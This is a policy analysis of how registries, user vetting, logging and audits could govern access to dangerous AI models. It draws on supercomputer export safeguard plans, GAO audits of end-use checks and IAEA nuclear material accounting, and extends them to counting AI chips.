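Marshall and colleagues draw the line differently for chatbots, sorting biological information into what anyone should get, what verified researchers should get, and a very small set that models should withhold from nearly everyone. This last set includes detailed help with getting round DNA screening, and only vetted biosecurity specialists who need to test models might see it. Their benchmark has 542 expert-written questions, with 249 in the most restricted set, 149 in the set for verified researchers and 144 in the open set.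 An AI registry would probably need a similar top category, because being registered is weak evidence that someone can be trusted with information that could help start a pandemic.

A biological model's training data may need protection too, because a skilled user with the data, the code and enough computing power can train an equally good copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for pathogen data and would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. Researchers who need the most sensitive data would run their code inside a secure computer system, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England already use patient records in this way.

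None of these controls can recover a model that is already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how hard it was to get, which suggests that most developers had not based access on risk.

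### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system that borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. It argues that nobody can reliably tell from a protein sequence whether it is dangerous, so the developer should focus more on who is asking for it. The system has three levels, and each user passes through all of them.

At the first level, a scientist applies through her university or company, which confirms her identity and vouches for her planned work. The AI developer decides which institutions to trust and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists. At the second level, software screens the sequences the model produces for similarity to known pathogens. The third level consists of monitoring her activity over time for repeated warnings or work that doesn't match her stated plans. A person reviews the evidence before anyone suspends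 her access.

Screening is more useful when users declare their purpose in advance, because reviewers can then compare flagged output with that purpose. If a scientist developing an influenza vaccine generates something like a viral protein, the software will flag it, and a reviewer will see that it fits her project. The same output would need an explanation if it came from someone who had declared that they were studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy.

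Feldman and colleagues present the Select Agent Program as a precedent because it, too, has the government set the rules and institutions manage daily access. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity. Under the Select Agent Program, the FBI checks each scientist and inspectors visit the laboratory. In the voluntary version of Know Your Scientist, the university does the vetting, and the main penalty for doing it badly is that its staff may lose access to the models. The anthrax case also weakens the argument for trusting institutions, since Ivins's own colleagues saw warning signs and did not report them. Monitoring by the developer is therefore essential, because it doesn't depend on colleagues reporting each other.

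### Whom vetting misses and whom it shuts out

An approved scientist can lend her login to someone else. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recognising users by how they type and move the cursor, though the system would need months of observation to learn each person's habits. Limits on how much data one account can download are simpler, and they reduce the damage even if nobody notices the borrower. The law could also do more to deter sharing. When a laboratory gives an unapproved person access to a select agent, the programme reports it to the FBI, whereas a scientist who shares an AI account usually risks only losing the account.

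A more basic objection is that nobody can verify intent. Feldman and colleagues accept that a patient insider could do legitimate work while slowly testing what the system will allow, and that a government could set up a false research institute. They reply that vetting still deters people acting alone and makes misuse easier to trace, and that banks have learned to uncover criminals behind complicated ownership structures. This is a reasonable defence of vetting as one safeguard among several, but the comparison with banks has limits, because a bank can miss some laundered money without disaster, whereas a single engineered pathogen might cause one.

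Vetting also excludes legitimate users. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the global South. The Kenyan researcher's company may have no publications and a website that is two years out of date. One interviewee wanted a person to judge such cases rather than an automatic check. That would be fairer, but it costs money, and small academic developers often have no staff to do it. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host the models and check the users.

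Feldman and colleagues would let an established institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for her. They also see little reason for people with no institution and no cutting-edge research to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. For the most dangerous tools, they are probably right. But a sponsor takes on the risk and may get nothing in return. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a sign that the outsider may be risky, though a university could just as easily refuse because its lawyers were too busy to handle the request.

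Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if their interests became known. A platform run by the US government could also deter foreign users. Having an independent operator hold the names, as suggested for resellers' customers, would help with both problems.

Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share a list of users excluded for misuse, but they leave the appeals process to each company. A scientist listed by mistake would have no guarantee that anyone outside the company that excluded her would review her case. The Select Agent Program at least bases its automatic refusals on grounds written into law and gives everyone it refuses a right of appeal.

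## Recording who uses a machine: supercomputer exports

The Select Agent Program vets everyone who has access to a dangerous microbe. More than a decade before it began, the United States and Japan wanted similar checks on the people using the supercomputers they sold abroad. A foreign weather service might run forecasts by day and lend the machine to missile designers at night, and an outside observer couldn't tell the difference. The two governments therefore wanted to control who logged in and what they ran.

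The United States and Japan had coordinated supercomputer exports since 1984, and on 6 June 1991 they finished a new round of talks. The White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater (1991), announced that sales to countries of concern, such as those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would require strict protections against misuse. The two governments would also consult each other before each such sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* listed the protections, including constant monitoring by security staff, inspection of programs, and audits of the computer's activity. There would also be limits on who could use the machine and what kinds of program they could run.

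### The Security Safeguard Plan

In the United States, the foreign user had to sign a Security Safeguard Plan containing these conditions to get the computer. Officials could choose from up to 36 conditions, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of American technology. The stricter ones included daily inspection of the usage logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant.

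About 90 percent of licences for Tier 3, the group of countries that included China, Russia and India, came with a standard security safeguard plan, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the text of one, as it stood after a 2006 revision of the rules.

Under the plan, the user may use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved, and not for anything connected with nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them. The user may not transfer the computer to another owner, even within the country, without permission. The user also may not upgrade it or link it to others to make it faster, which was the usual way to get around the speed limits.

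The plan defines "computational access" as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program". This includes running the system as an administrator, but not looking up stored data or entering transactions into an approved program. The plan's rules on remote use and usage logs cover people with computational access, so they apply to a programmer who maintains a bank's software but not to a clerk who types payments into it.

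An AI registry could use a similar distinction. If a company sells a tool that scans a customer's own website and lists missing patches, the customer is more like the clerk, even if a restricted model does the scanning. Someone who can type any request into the same model is more like the programmer, because she can get it to write and run a program by asking in plain English. Only she would need an entry in the registry, but the toolmaker would have to make sure that its customers couldn't use the model for other work.

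The site's security staff must decide whether each user is acceptable, given the approved purposes. They supervise new accounts and change passwords frequently, at unpredictable intervals. Anyone whose activity breaks the licence conditions loses their password. The staff monitor security round the clock, inspect programs when necessary and remove any that the licence doesn't allow. Software on the machine must detect attempted break-ins, limit usage and record who did what.

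Nationals of six countries (Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) may not use the computer without US permission. Commercial buyers only have to stop these nationals from programming it. For example, an Iranian accountant at a Kuwaiti oil company could use the approved accounting software but couldn't write her own.

Remote computational access needs BIS's authorisation, and the buyer must then keep an audit trail of all users. BIS's guidance required licence applications to state whether there would be remote users, where they would be and how much access they would have. If remote users could run any program they liked, each remote site might need its own addendum to the plan, usually signed by someone there. A large company whose branches ran only fixed business software needed just one plan. BIS was collecting information about remote users of computing power some two decades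 before its 2026 rule on rented AI chips.

The user must keep logs for at least two years and show them to BIS on request. It must also admit US inspectors at short notice. The inspectors may analyse any program on the machine, compare the logs with the approved uses and check that everyone using the machine is acceptable. If the user suspects a security breach, it must immediately tell the exporter's representatives, though the plan doesn't require it to tell the US government directly.

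Most commercial buyers needed only their own signature on the plan. If the buyer was a military body or a university, or the computer was especially fast, an agency of the buyer's government usually had to certify the plan too. The exporter could help find the right agency but couldn't handle the signed document. The agency gave it to an official at the US embassy, who forwarded it to BIS. This route was safer than the one for CoCom's import certificates, which passed through private parties on the way to the licensing office.

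### What remains in the rules

In April 2006 BIS replaced the section of its regulations on these plans with a shorter requirement elsewhere, which was still in force in August 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, anyone applying to export a high-performance computer to Tier 3, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, or to export parts for upgrading one already there, must include a plan signed by the end user. The regulation refers applicants to a sample on BIS's website for the plan's contents, so the clauses on passwords and two-year logs are in the sample, not the regulation.

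Exporters who ship the faster machines to Tier 3 countries must also report the shipments by the end of the following month. The Code of Federal Regulations' *High performance computers* requires the report to include the end user's name and contact details and the computer's serial numbers, and exporters must send it by courier to an office in Washington.

The regulation that requires the plan also covers the AI chips that BIS has been willing to consider licensing for export to China since January 2026. The applicant must list certain remote users in advance and describe the physical security at the recipient's site. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that the recipient won't pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these statements. But the required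 certification doesn't include a promise to keep usage logs, so BIS may know who was supposed to use the chips but have no record of who actually used them.

### The notifications of 1998 and 1999

Under the 1996 rules, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in Tier 3 countries without a licence, and they decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian. Several American computers soon went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. (In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations over sales to one of the laboratories and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.) In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies had 10 days to review the sale,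 and if any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence.

GAO found in a 1999 audit that exporters notified Commerce of 938 proposed sales between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies allowed 828 without a licence, returned nine as incomplete and sent 101 to licensing. Commerce approved 16 of those 101, refused six and returned 79 without a decision. All 16 approvals required the buyer to comply with a Security Safeguard Plan.

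Returning an application blocked the sale just as a refusal would. Commerce returned some applications because the exporter had not supplied missing information within 30 days, typically about the end users, the remote users or whoever would install the machine. It returned others because the customer had cancelled or the exporter had switched to computers below 2,000 MTOPS that needed no licence. Commerce had no system for tracking whether an exporter later resubmitted an application, so it relied on exporters to mention it or on its licensing officers to remember.

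Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had previously received American supercomputers without a licence. Commerce pointed out that these were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the share was small but thought the cases proved that notification could identify suspect buyers.

The 828 sales that went ahead are harder to interpret. According to a Defense Department study quoted by the House Select Committee, officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. Some buyers may therefore have passed only because officials knew nothing about them. An AI registry should record whether the checker found evidence that an applicant was legitimate or merely found nothing against it, because a new shell company would easily pass the second test.

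### Visits, and China's conditions

Congress also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported, with or without a licence, to Tier 3 countries after 18 November 1997. In the first year exporters shipped 390, and Commerce completed visits to 104, or 27 percent.

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
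| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Others | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

China accounted for 190 of the 286 computers without a completed visit. Of these, 105 went unvisited because China had refused all such visits before June 1998, citing sovereignty. China then reached an arrangement with Commerce, but it did not cover another 82 computers because they had been shipped without a licence or a Chinese end-user certificate. (These two groups add up to the 187 unverified computers in China that GAO reports elsewhere in its audit.) Requests to visit the last three were pending.

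The arrangement was weak even for the computers it covered. According to the House Select Committee, China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check. US embassy staff could attend only if invited, and China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived. A buyer could therefore wait six months and then misuse the computer without facing a check. The committee called the agreement useless, a fair judgment given that it had produced only one completed visit.

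Like China, Britain, Germany and France didn't let US officials make these visits, but GAO's 1998 audit noted that the three European countries did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This works if the exporting country trusts the other government, but it is little help when that government may be diverting the computer itself. The same arrangement could suit the Finnish agency that vouches for a water utility.

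The Select Committee described a case that officials uncovered without a routine visit. In December 1996, a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a supercomputer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, the computer was resold to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which the reseller described as an educational institute. A Commerce official heard of the sale and enquired through the US embassy. A Chinese ministry first denied that the institute had military ties, then said that it didn't exist and that the real buyer was a company, which reportedly belonged to China's defence technology commission. Sun got the machine back in November 1997. The end-use statements were apparently false, and Sun had been relying on the reseller to know who the customer was.

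Commerce thought it futile to pursue the older Chinese shipments. It also complained that the compulsory visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce couldn't name any other visit it had missed for lack of staff. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the part of the law that required the visits, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

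### Location and use

All 104 completed visits had favourable results, meaning that officials had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or exemption under which it was exported. Another visit, which Commerce had not yet completed, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore detect a machine that had gone to the wrong place.

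The visits were much worse at detecting misuse than at confirming a computer's location. An inspector could compare the serial number on the cabinet with the export papers. Commerce's guidelines also told inspectors to check who had remote access and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial building. But a user could delete weapons software before the inspectors arrived, and the computer would look no different. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. To detect misuse, someone would have to examine the computer's internal data, which GAO considered possible but costly and intrusive. The officials making the visits had no computer-specific training.

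The logs required by the Security Safeguard Plan were supposed to help with this. But when GAO asked about them in 1998, Commerce officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring ultimately the exporter's responsibility, although an exporter that reported a customer for misuse would probably lose that customer's next order.

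So the plans created detailed records of users, but by 1998 the licensing department wasn't reading them. Reading them might not have been enough to catch misuse, because the user's own staff kept the logs. A commercial bank had little reason to falsify them, but a state laboratory doing secret weapons work could have edited them or kept a second set.

The United States did little better at home. The Select Committee found that foreign researchers were using supercomputers at US national weapons laboratories, and Commerce officials couldn't recall any of those laboratories applying for a deemed-export licence. The committee wrote that without an effective audit of the programs Chinese users ran, the laboratories couldn't be sure that nobody was using the machines to design weapons. It also considered remote use over the internet a deemed export, a broader view than BIS later took in its advisory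 opinions.

### The 2004 audit

GAO reviewed these visits again in 2004, this time for dual-use goods in general. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. It attached conditions to 99 percent of them, and other departments often agreed not to object because of these conditions. Commerce made visits for 428 of the licences, about 6 percent.

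GAO's auditors went to, or spoke to representatives of, 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that had received such visits. Only five had a copy of their licence conditions. Another 13 said they knew the conditions but had nothing in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, the company produced the terms and conditions of the sales contract. Nine of the 25 said the visiting officials had never brought up the licence conditions.

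The visits were often superficial. In 62 of them, officials gave a favourable rating without seeing the item. In Russia they visited a company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations, found that all but one of the cameras were away, and accepted the company's assurance that it was following the rules. In about a quarter of the 428 cases they visited the importer instead of the end user. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had received no training in fields such as electronics and information security.

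Inspections went better when the inspectors were better prepared. In February 2003 Commerce sent engineers to inspect chipmaking equipment in China after a day's training on the tools and how to recognise misuse. They concluded that the company was complying with its licence conditions. GAO recommended more such training. It also wanted exporters to give users the licence conditions in writing, which BIS's rules now require.

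Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of the visits, which were one of several sources of information. A bad result put a company on an internal watch list but didn't prevent it from getting another licence. Officials said none of the enforcement cases closed by then had started with a visit, though their database didn't record how cases began. The visits may still have deterred some buyers, but neither GAO nor Commerce could measure this effect.

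### The odds of finding a diversion

Suppose officials pick 6 percent of licences at random, and 10 of the licences hide a diversion. Each diverter has a 94 percent chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all 10 escape is 0.94 multiplied by itself 10 times, or about 54 percent. Officials therefore have about a 46 percent chance of visiting even one of them:

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46

A visit may also miss the diversion. If officials recognise it half the time, each diverter's chance of being caught falls to 3 percent, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 26 percent. Even if inspectors never missed a diversion, officials would have to make visits for about 21 percent of licences to have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one diverter. For the 7,680 licences in GAO's audit, this would have meant roughly 1,580 visits instead of 428.

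Commerce concentrated its visits on the items and destinations that worried it most, and 72 percent of the visits involved technology that would significantly advance a weapons programme. Good targeting should improve the odds of catching a diverter, but inspectors also have to be able to get in, and a diverter in China in early 1998 ran no risk of a visit.

### When the provider holds the log

With a hosted AI model, the provider creates the log on its own computers as the user works. The user can't edit it, and nobody needs a visa or a ministry's permission to read it. The provider can also have software review every account, raising the share checked from 6 percent to 100 percent.

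Checking every user matters more than the quality of each check. If 10 of 7,680 approved users are misusing a model and the software detects 30 percent of such cases, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A mediocre check of all users is therefore far more likely to catch misuse than a perfect check of 6 percent of them.

If the same software wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users, it will on average produce about 77 false alarms alongside three real cases. Somebody then has to investigate 80 people to find three, and most of the 80 will be security professionals whose work requires them to make alarming requests.

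The provider usually can't tell from the log which is which. If the engineer at the Finnish water utility asks for a way to break into a pump controller, the log won't show whether the controller belongs to her utility or to a neighbouring one. To find out, someone would have to contact her employer or look at the equipment, much as BIS does on a visit. The provider's advantage over BIS is that it can use the log to decide which few users to ask about, and what to ask them.

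The Security Safeguard Plan's two-year retention period would be useful too, because an attack may be discovered long after the attacker used the model. But two years of an engineer's requests could become a list of her utility's weaknesses, which would be valuable to a thief. A provider could reduce this risk by deleting the text of requests sooner and keeping only the account, the date and the type of task for the full two years.

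Outsiders would also have to trust the provider. The Commerce Department left monitoring to exporters that wanted to keep their customers, and an AI company has the same conflict of interest. It might overlook suspicious requests from a large client or fail to log what its own staff do with the model, and the Finnish government would have no way of knowing.

An auditor could test the log as GAO tested the regulators of radioactive material, by opening accounts under cover, making requests that should raise an alarm and checking whether the provider recorded and noticed them. This would expose a careless provider, but a dishonest one could still log outsiders faithfully and leave out a favoured customer. The auditor would therefore also need to compare the logged requests with an independent measure of how much work the provider's chips had done. The provider would have to explain a large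 gap, but the auditor would probably not notice a few hundred missing requests.

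## Accounting for material: nuclear safeguards

Comparing a provider's log with the work its chips have done would be a kind of stocktaking, similar to what nuclear inspectors have done for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks the declaration. The accounts, measurements and inspections involved are called nuclear safeguards. They have to allow for a government that lies with the help of its plant operators, whereas an export office mainly worries that a foreign buyer will lie.

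### How inspectors check a declaration

The state first sends the agency the design of each plant, including its layout and where material enters and leaves. The agency divides the plant into areas and chooses points for measuring the material that moves between them. The plant's operator keeps a ledger of every batch that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the state reports these changes to the agency. Usually about once a year, the operator counts and measures all the material on hand.

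Inspectors attend this stocktaking and compare the ledger with the state's reports and with supporting documents such as weighing records. They then check some of the material itself. They may weigh a container, measure its radiation, or take a small sample for chemical analysis. They rarely check everything. For fresh reactor fuel, they might examine enough items to have a 50 percent chance of noticing a gross defect, such as a dummy in place of real fuel.

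The agency also matches each shipment that one plant reports with the receipt that another reports. In an example from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the sender records 100 kg for a drum of uranium and the receiver measures 95 kg, so someone has to explain the missing 5 kg. The glossary also lists ways an operator could cheat, such as overstating what it shipped or threw away, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

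### How much, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so a finished bomb could contain less.

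How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The table combines the agency's estimates with the detection goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxides and similar compounds | 1 month |
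| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the weapon parts could be ready before the month is up. The agency's estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, but they also assume that the cheating state has already built and tested everything else. The quantities may also be too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut them to about an eighth for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would put plutonium at about 1 kg.

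### The balance at a reprocessing plant

At the end of each accounting period, the agency looks at how much material the books cannot explain:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At most reactors, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count. Material is much harder to account for at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The plutonium then passes through the plant as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the equipment or ends up in the waste, and every measurement has some error.

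Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg. Then 30 kg is unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities. This could be a theft or a measurement error. The agency's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent for this kind of plant, which for 8,000 kg is a standard deviation of 80 kg. The records would therefore quite often be off by 30 kg even if nothing had been stolen.

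The agency therefore needs an alarm level high enough that honest plants seldom reach it. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss must be larger still to set off the alarm reliably, since measurement errors can hide part of it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

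3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

If someone stole exactly 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this calculation in 1990 for the reprocessing plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho, and got 246 kg. Lyman reports that the agency had used the same formula to set itself a realistic goal, but later dropped that goal from its published criteria. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that it also concealed an embarrassing number.

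More frequent stocktaking would make smaller losses detectable. If the plant took stock every month, it would process about 667 kg between counts and could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. But the operator would have to interrupt production to measure everything, and a patient thief could still take 1 kg a month undetected.

Large discrepancies have occurred in practice. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, and the operator thought it was stuck inside the equipment. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

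At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The accounting staff noticed the discrepancy before the safety staff did, which is a point in favor of material accounting. But they noticed it in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, while the European inspectors' detection goal for the plant was one month. A theft would presumably have been harder to detect than this accidental leak, because a thief would have taken less and tried to hide it.

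Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of reprocessing. Instruments have also improved since he wrote. The 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, though the agency's 2022 glossary still uses it. Even if the true error were 0.25 percent, the reliably detectable loss would be 66 kg, or eight significant quantities.

### Seals, cameras and detectors

Since the material balance would miss the theft of 8 kg, inspectors also have to watch the ways out of the plant. Cameras record movements in storage areas, and radiation detectors at openings can show whether nuclear material has passed through. Both can work without an inspector present. If the state agrees, they send their data to the agency over an encrypted link.

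An inspector can also seal a container after measuring its contents. The seal will show if someone has opened the container, but it can't prevent them from cutting it. Simple seals use a wire and a body with unique markings. More advanced ones monitor a loop of optical fibre and record each opening. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector doesn't need to measure the contents again.

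Some instruments monitor how a plant is used. For example, the agency can measure the temperature and flow of a research reactor's cooling water to work out how much power the reactor has produced. This can reveal whether the operator has used it to make undeclared plutonium.

The best safeguards arrangements are made when a plant is being designed. Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* describes a laboratory at Rokkasho that Japan and the agency operate jointly, and automatic measuring systems that Japan developed for a new fuel plant. A failed camera or broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing. To find out, the agency has to measure the material again, and in a plant full of liquid and powder it faces the original measurement problem.

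### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors extraordinary powers to search the country, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting to check declared reactor fuel. The declared material was where the records listed it, but inspectors had little authority to look in the other buildings.

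In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2. Existing agreements allowed some of the improvements it proposed, but others needed new legal powers, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), each state signs its own version with the agency, which then gets wider access to information and sites so it can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

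Under the protocol, a state also declares activities that involve no nuclear material, such as certain research and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice. They can also wipe a wall or machine with clean cotton and send the cotton for analysis. A single particle a few thousandths of a millimetre across can show that someone has handled highly enriched uranium. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors may first wipe their own hands and clothes to check that they haven't brought particles with them.

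By mid-2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, bringing the total to about 146. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It may then inspect some plants less intensively, which gives states a reason to be open. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 states with this conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Ukraine did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of its nuclear material.

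States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that excuses them from most routine checks. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the original version was a weakness and wrote a stricter one. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 15 states still had the old text at the end of 2024. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states. An agreement on data centres would probably need a similar exemption for countries with few chips, and the exemption should lapse automatically when they import more.

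The Additional Protocol makes it harder to hide a secret programme like Iraq's, but Lyman reports that the agency's head of nuclear safeguards conceded it could not guarantee that every secret site would be found. Inspectors still need some reason to visit a particular building.

### Iran without inspectors

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and IAEA inspections then confirmed violations. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for some years, but never brought it into force. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

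On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

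As of mid-November 2026, inspectors had no access to Iran's important nuclear sites. They had visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September but had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about shortly before the first war (both details are from JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Before June 2025, the agency carried out inspections in Iran almost every day.

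The agency cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, or what condition it is in. Enriched to 60 percent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is unverified, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency has not found that Iran diverted anything, and some of the uranium may be under rubble. But it aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, and it has been unable to check for more than 16 months.

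Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses its enemies of using inspections as legal cover for military strikes. The IAEA replies that no state can suspend its inspection agreement. The agency has the better legal argument, but inspection carries a real risk, because a state that declares everything gives an accurate description of its nuclear sites to an organisation whose members include its enemies. Governments would have the same worry about declaring their largest data centres, particularly if their armed forces used them.

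### A balance for chips

A material balance can reveal the theft of plutonium because the theft reduces the plant's stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing. A model's answers can also be copied. An approved user who asks for an exploit can send it to a hundred people, and the provider's records will still show one request. A user registry therefore can't account for what its users have received in the way that a nuclear plant accounts for plutonium.

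Chips are much more like nuclear material, and in one respect they are easier to account for, because they can be counted without measurement error. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 3,000 chips, receives 1,000, returns 40 faulty ones and counts 3,948 at the end. Twelve are missing, so the operator has to find them or explain where they went.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system based on this similarity. An international AI agency would set standards for national regulation and monitor compliance. Only states that met the standards could import the most advanced chips, which would carry unique identifiers, and auditors would make random checks that the chips were at their registered locations. Belfield points out that chip supply is unusually concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's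 list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A state that refused inspection would therefore have few other sources of chips.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds that large training runs use a lot of power and need visible buildings. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, so they might fill some of the role that cotton swabs play in detecting undeclared uranium work. Ansari also argues that chips, like the IAEA's seals, don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence.

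Counting chips shows where they are but not how they are being used, so an inspector could try to account for computing time. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. If inspectors could measure actual use with a standard deviation of 1 percent and compare it with the jobs the operator declared, then by the same reasoning as for plutonium, they could reliably detect about 2.9 million undeclared chip-hours.

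| Hidden use | Chip-hours needed | Compared with the detectable amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 10^26 operations | About 70 million | 24 times as much |
| Training a model with 10^25 operations | About 7 million | 2.4 times as much |
| One attacker using eight chips for five hours | 40 | 1/72,000 as much |

(The training figures assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed.)

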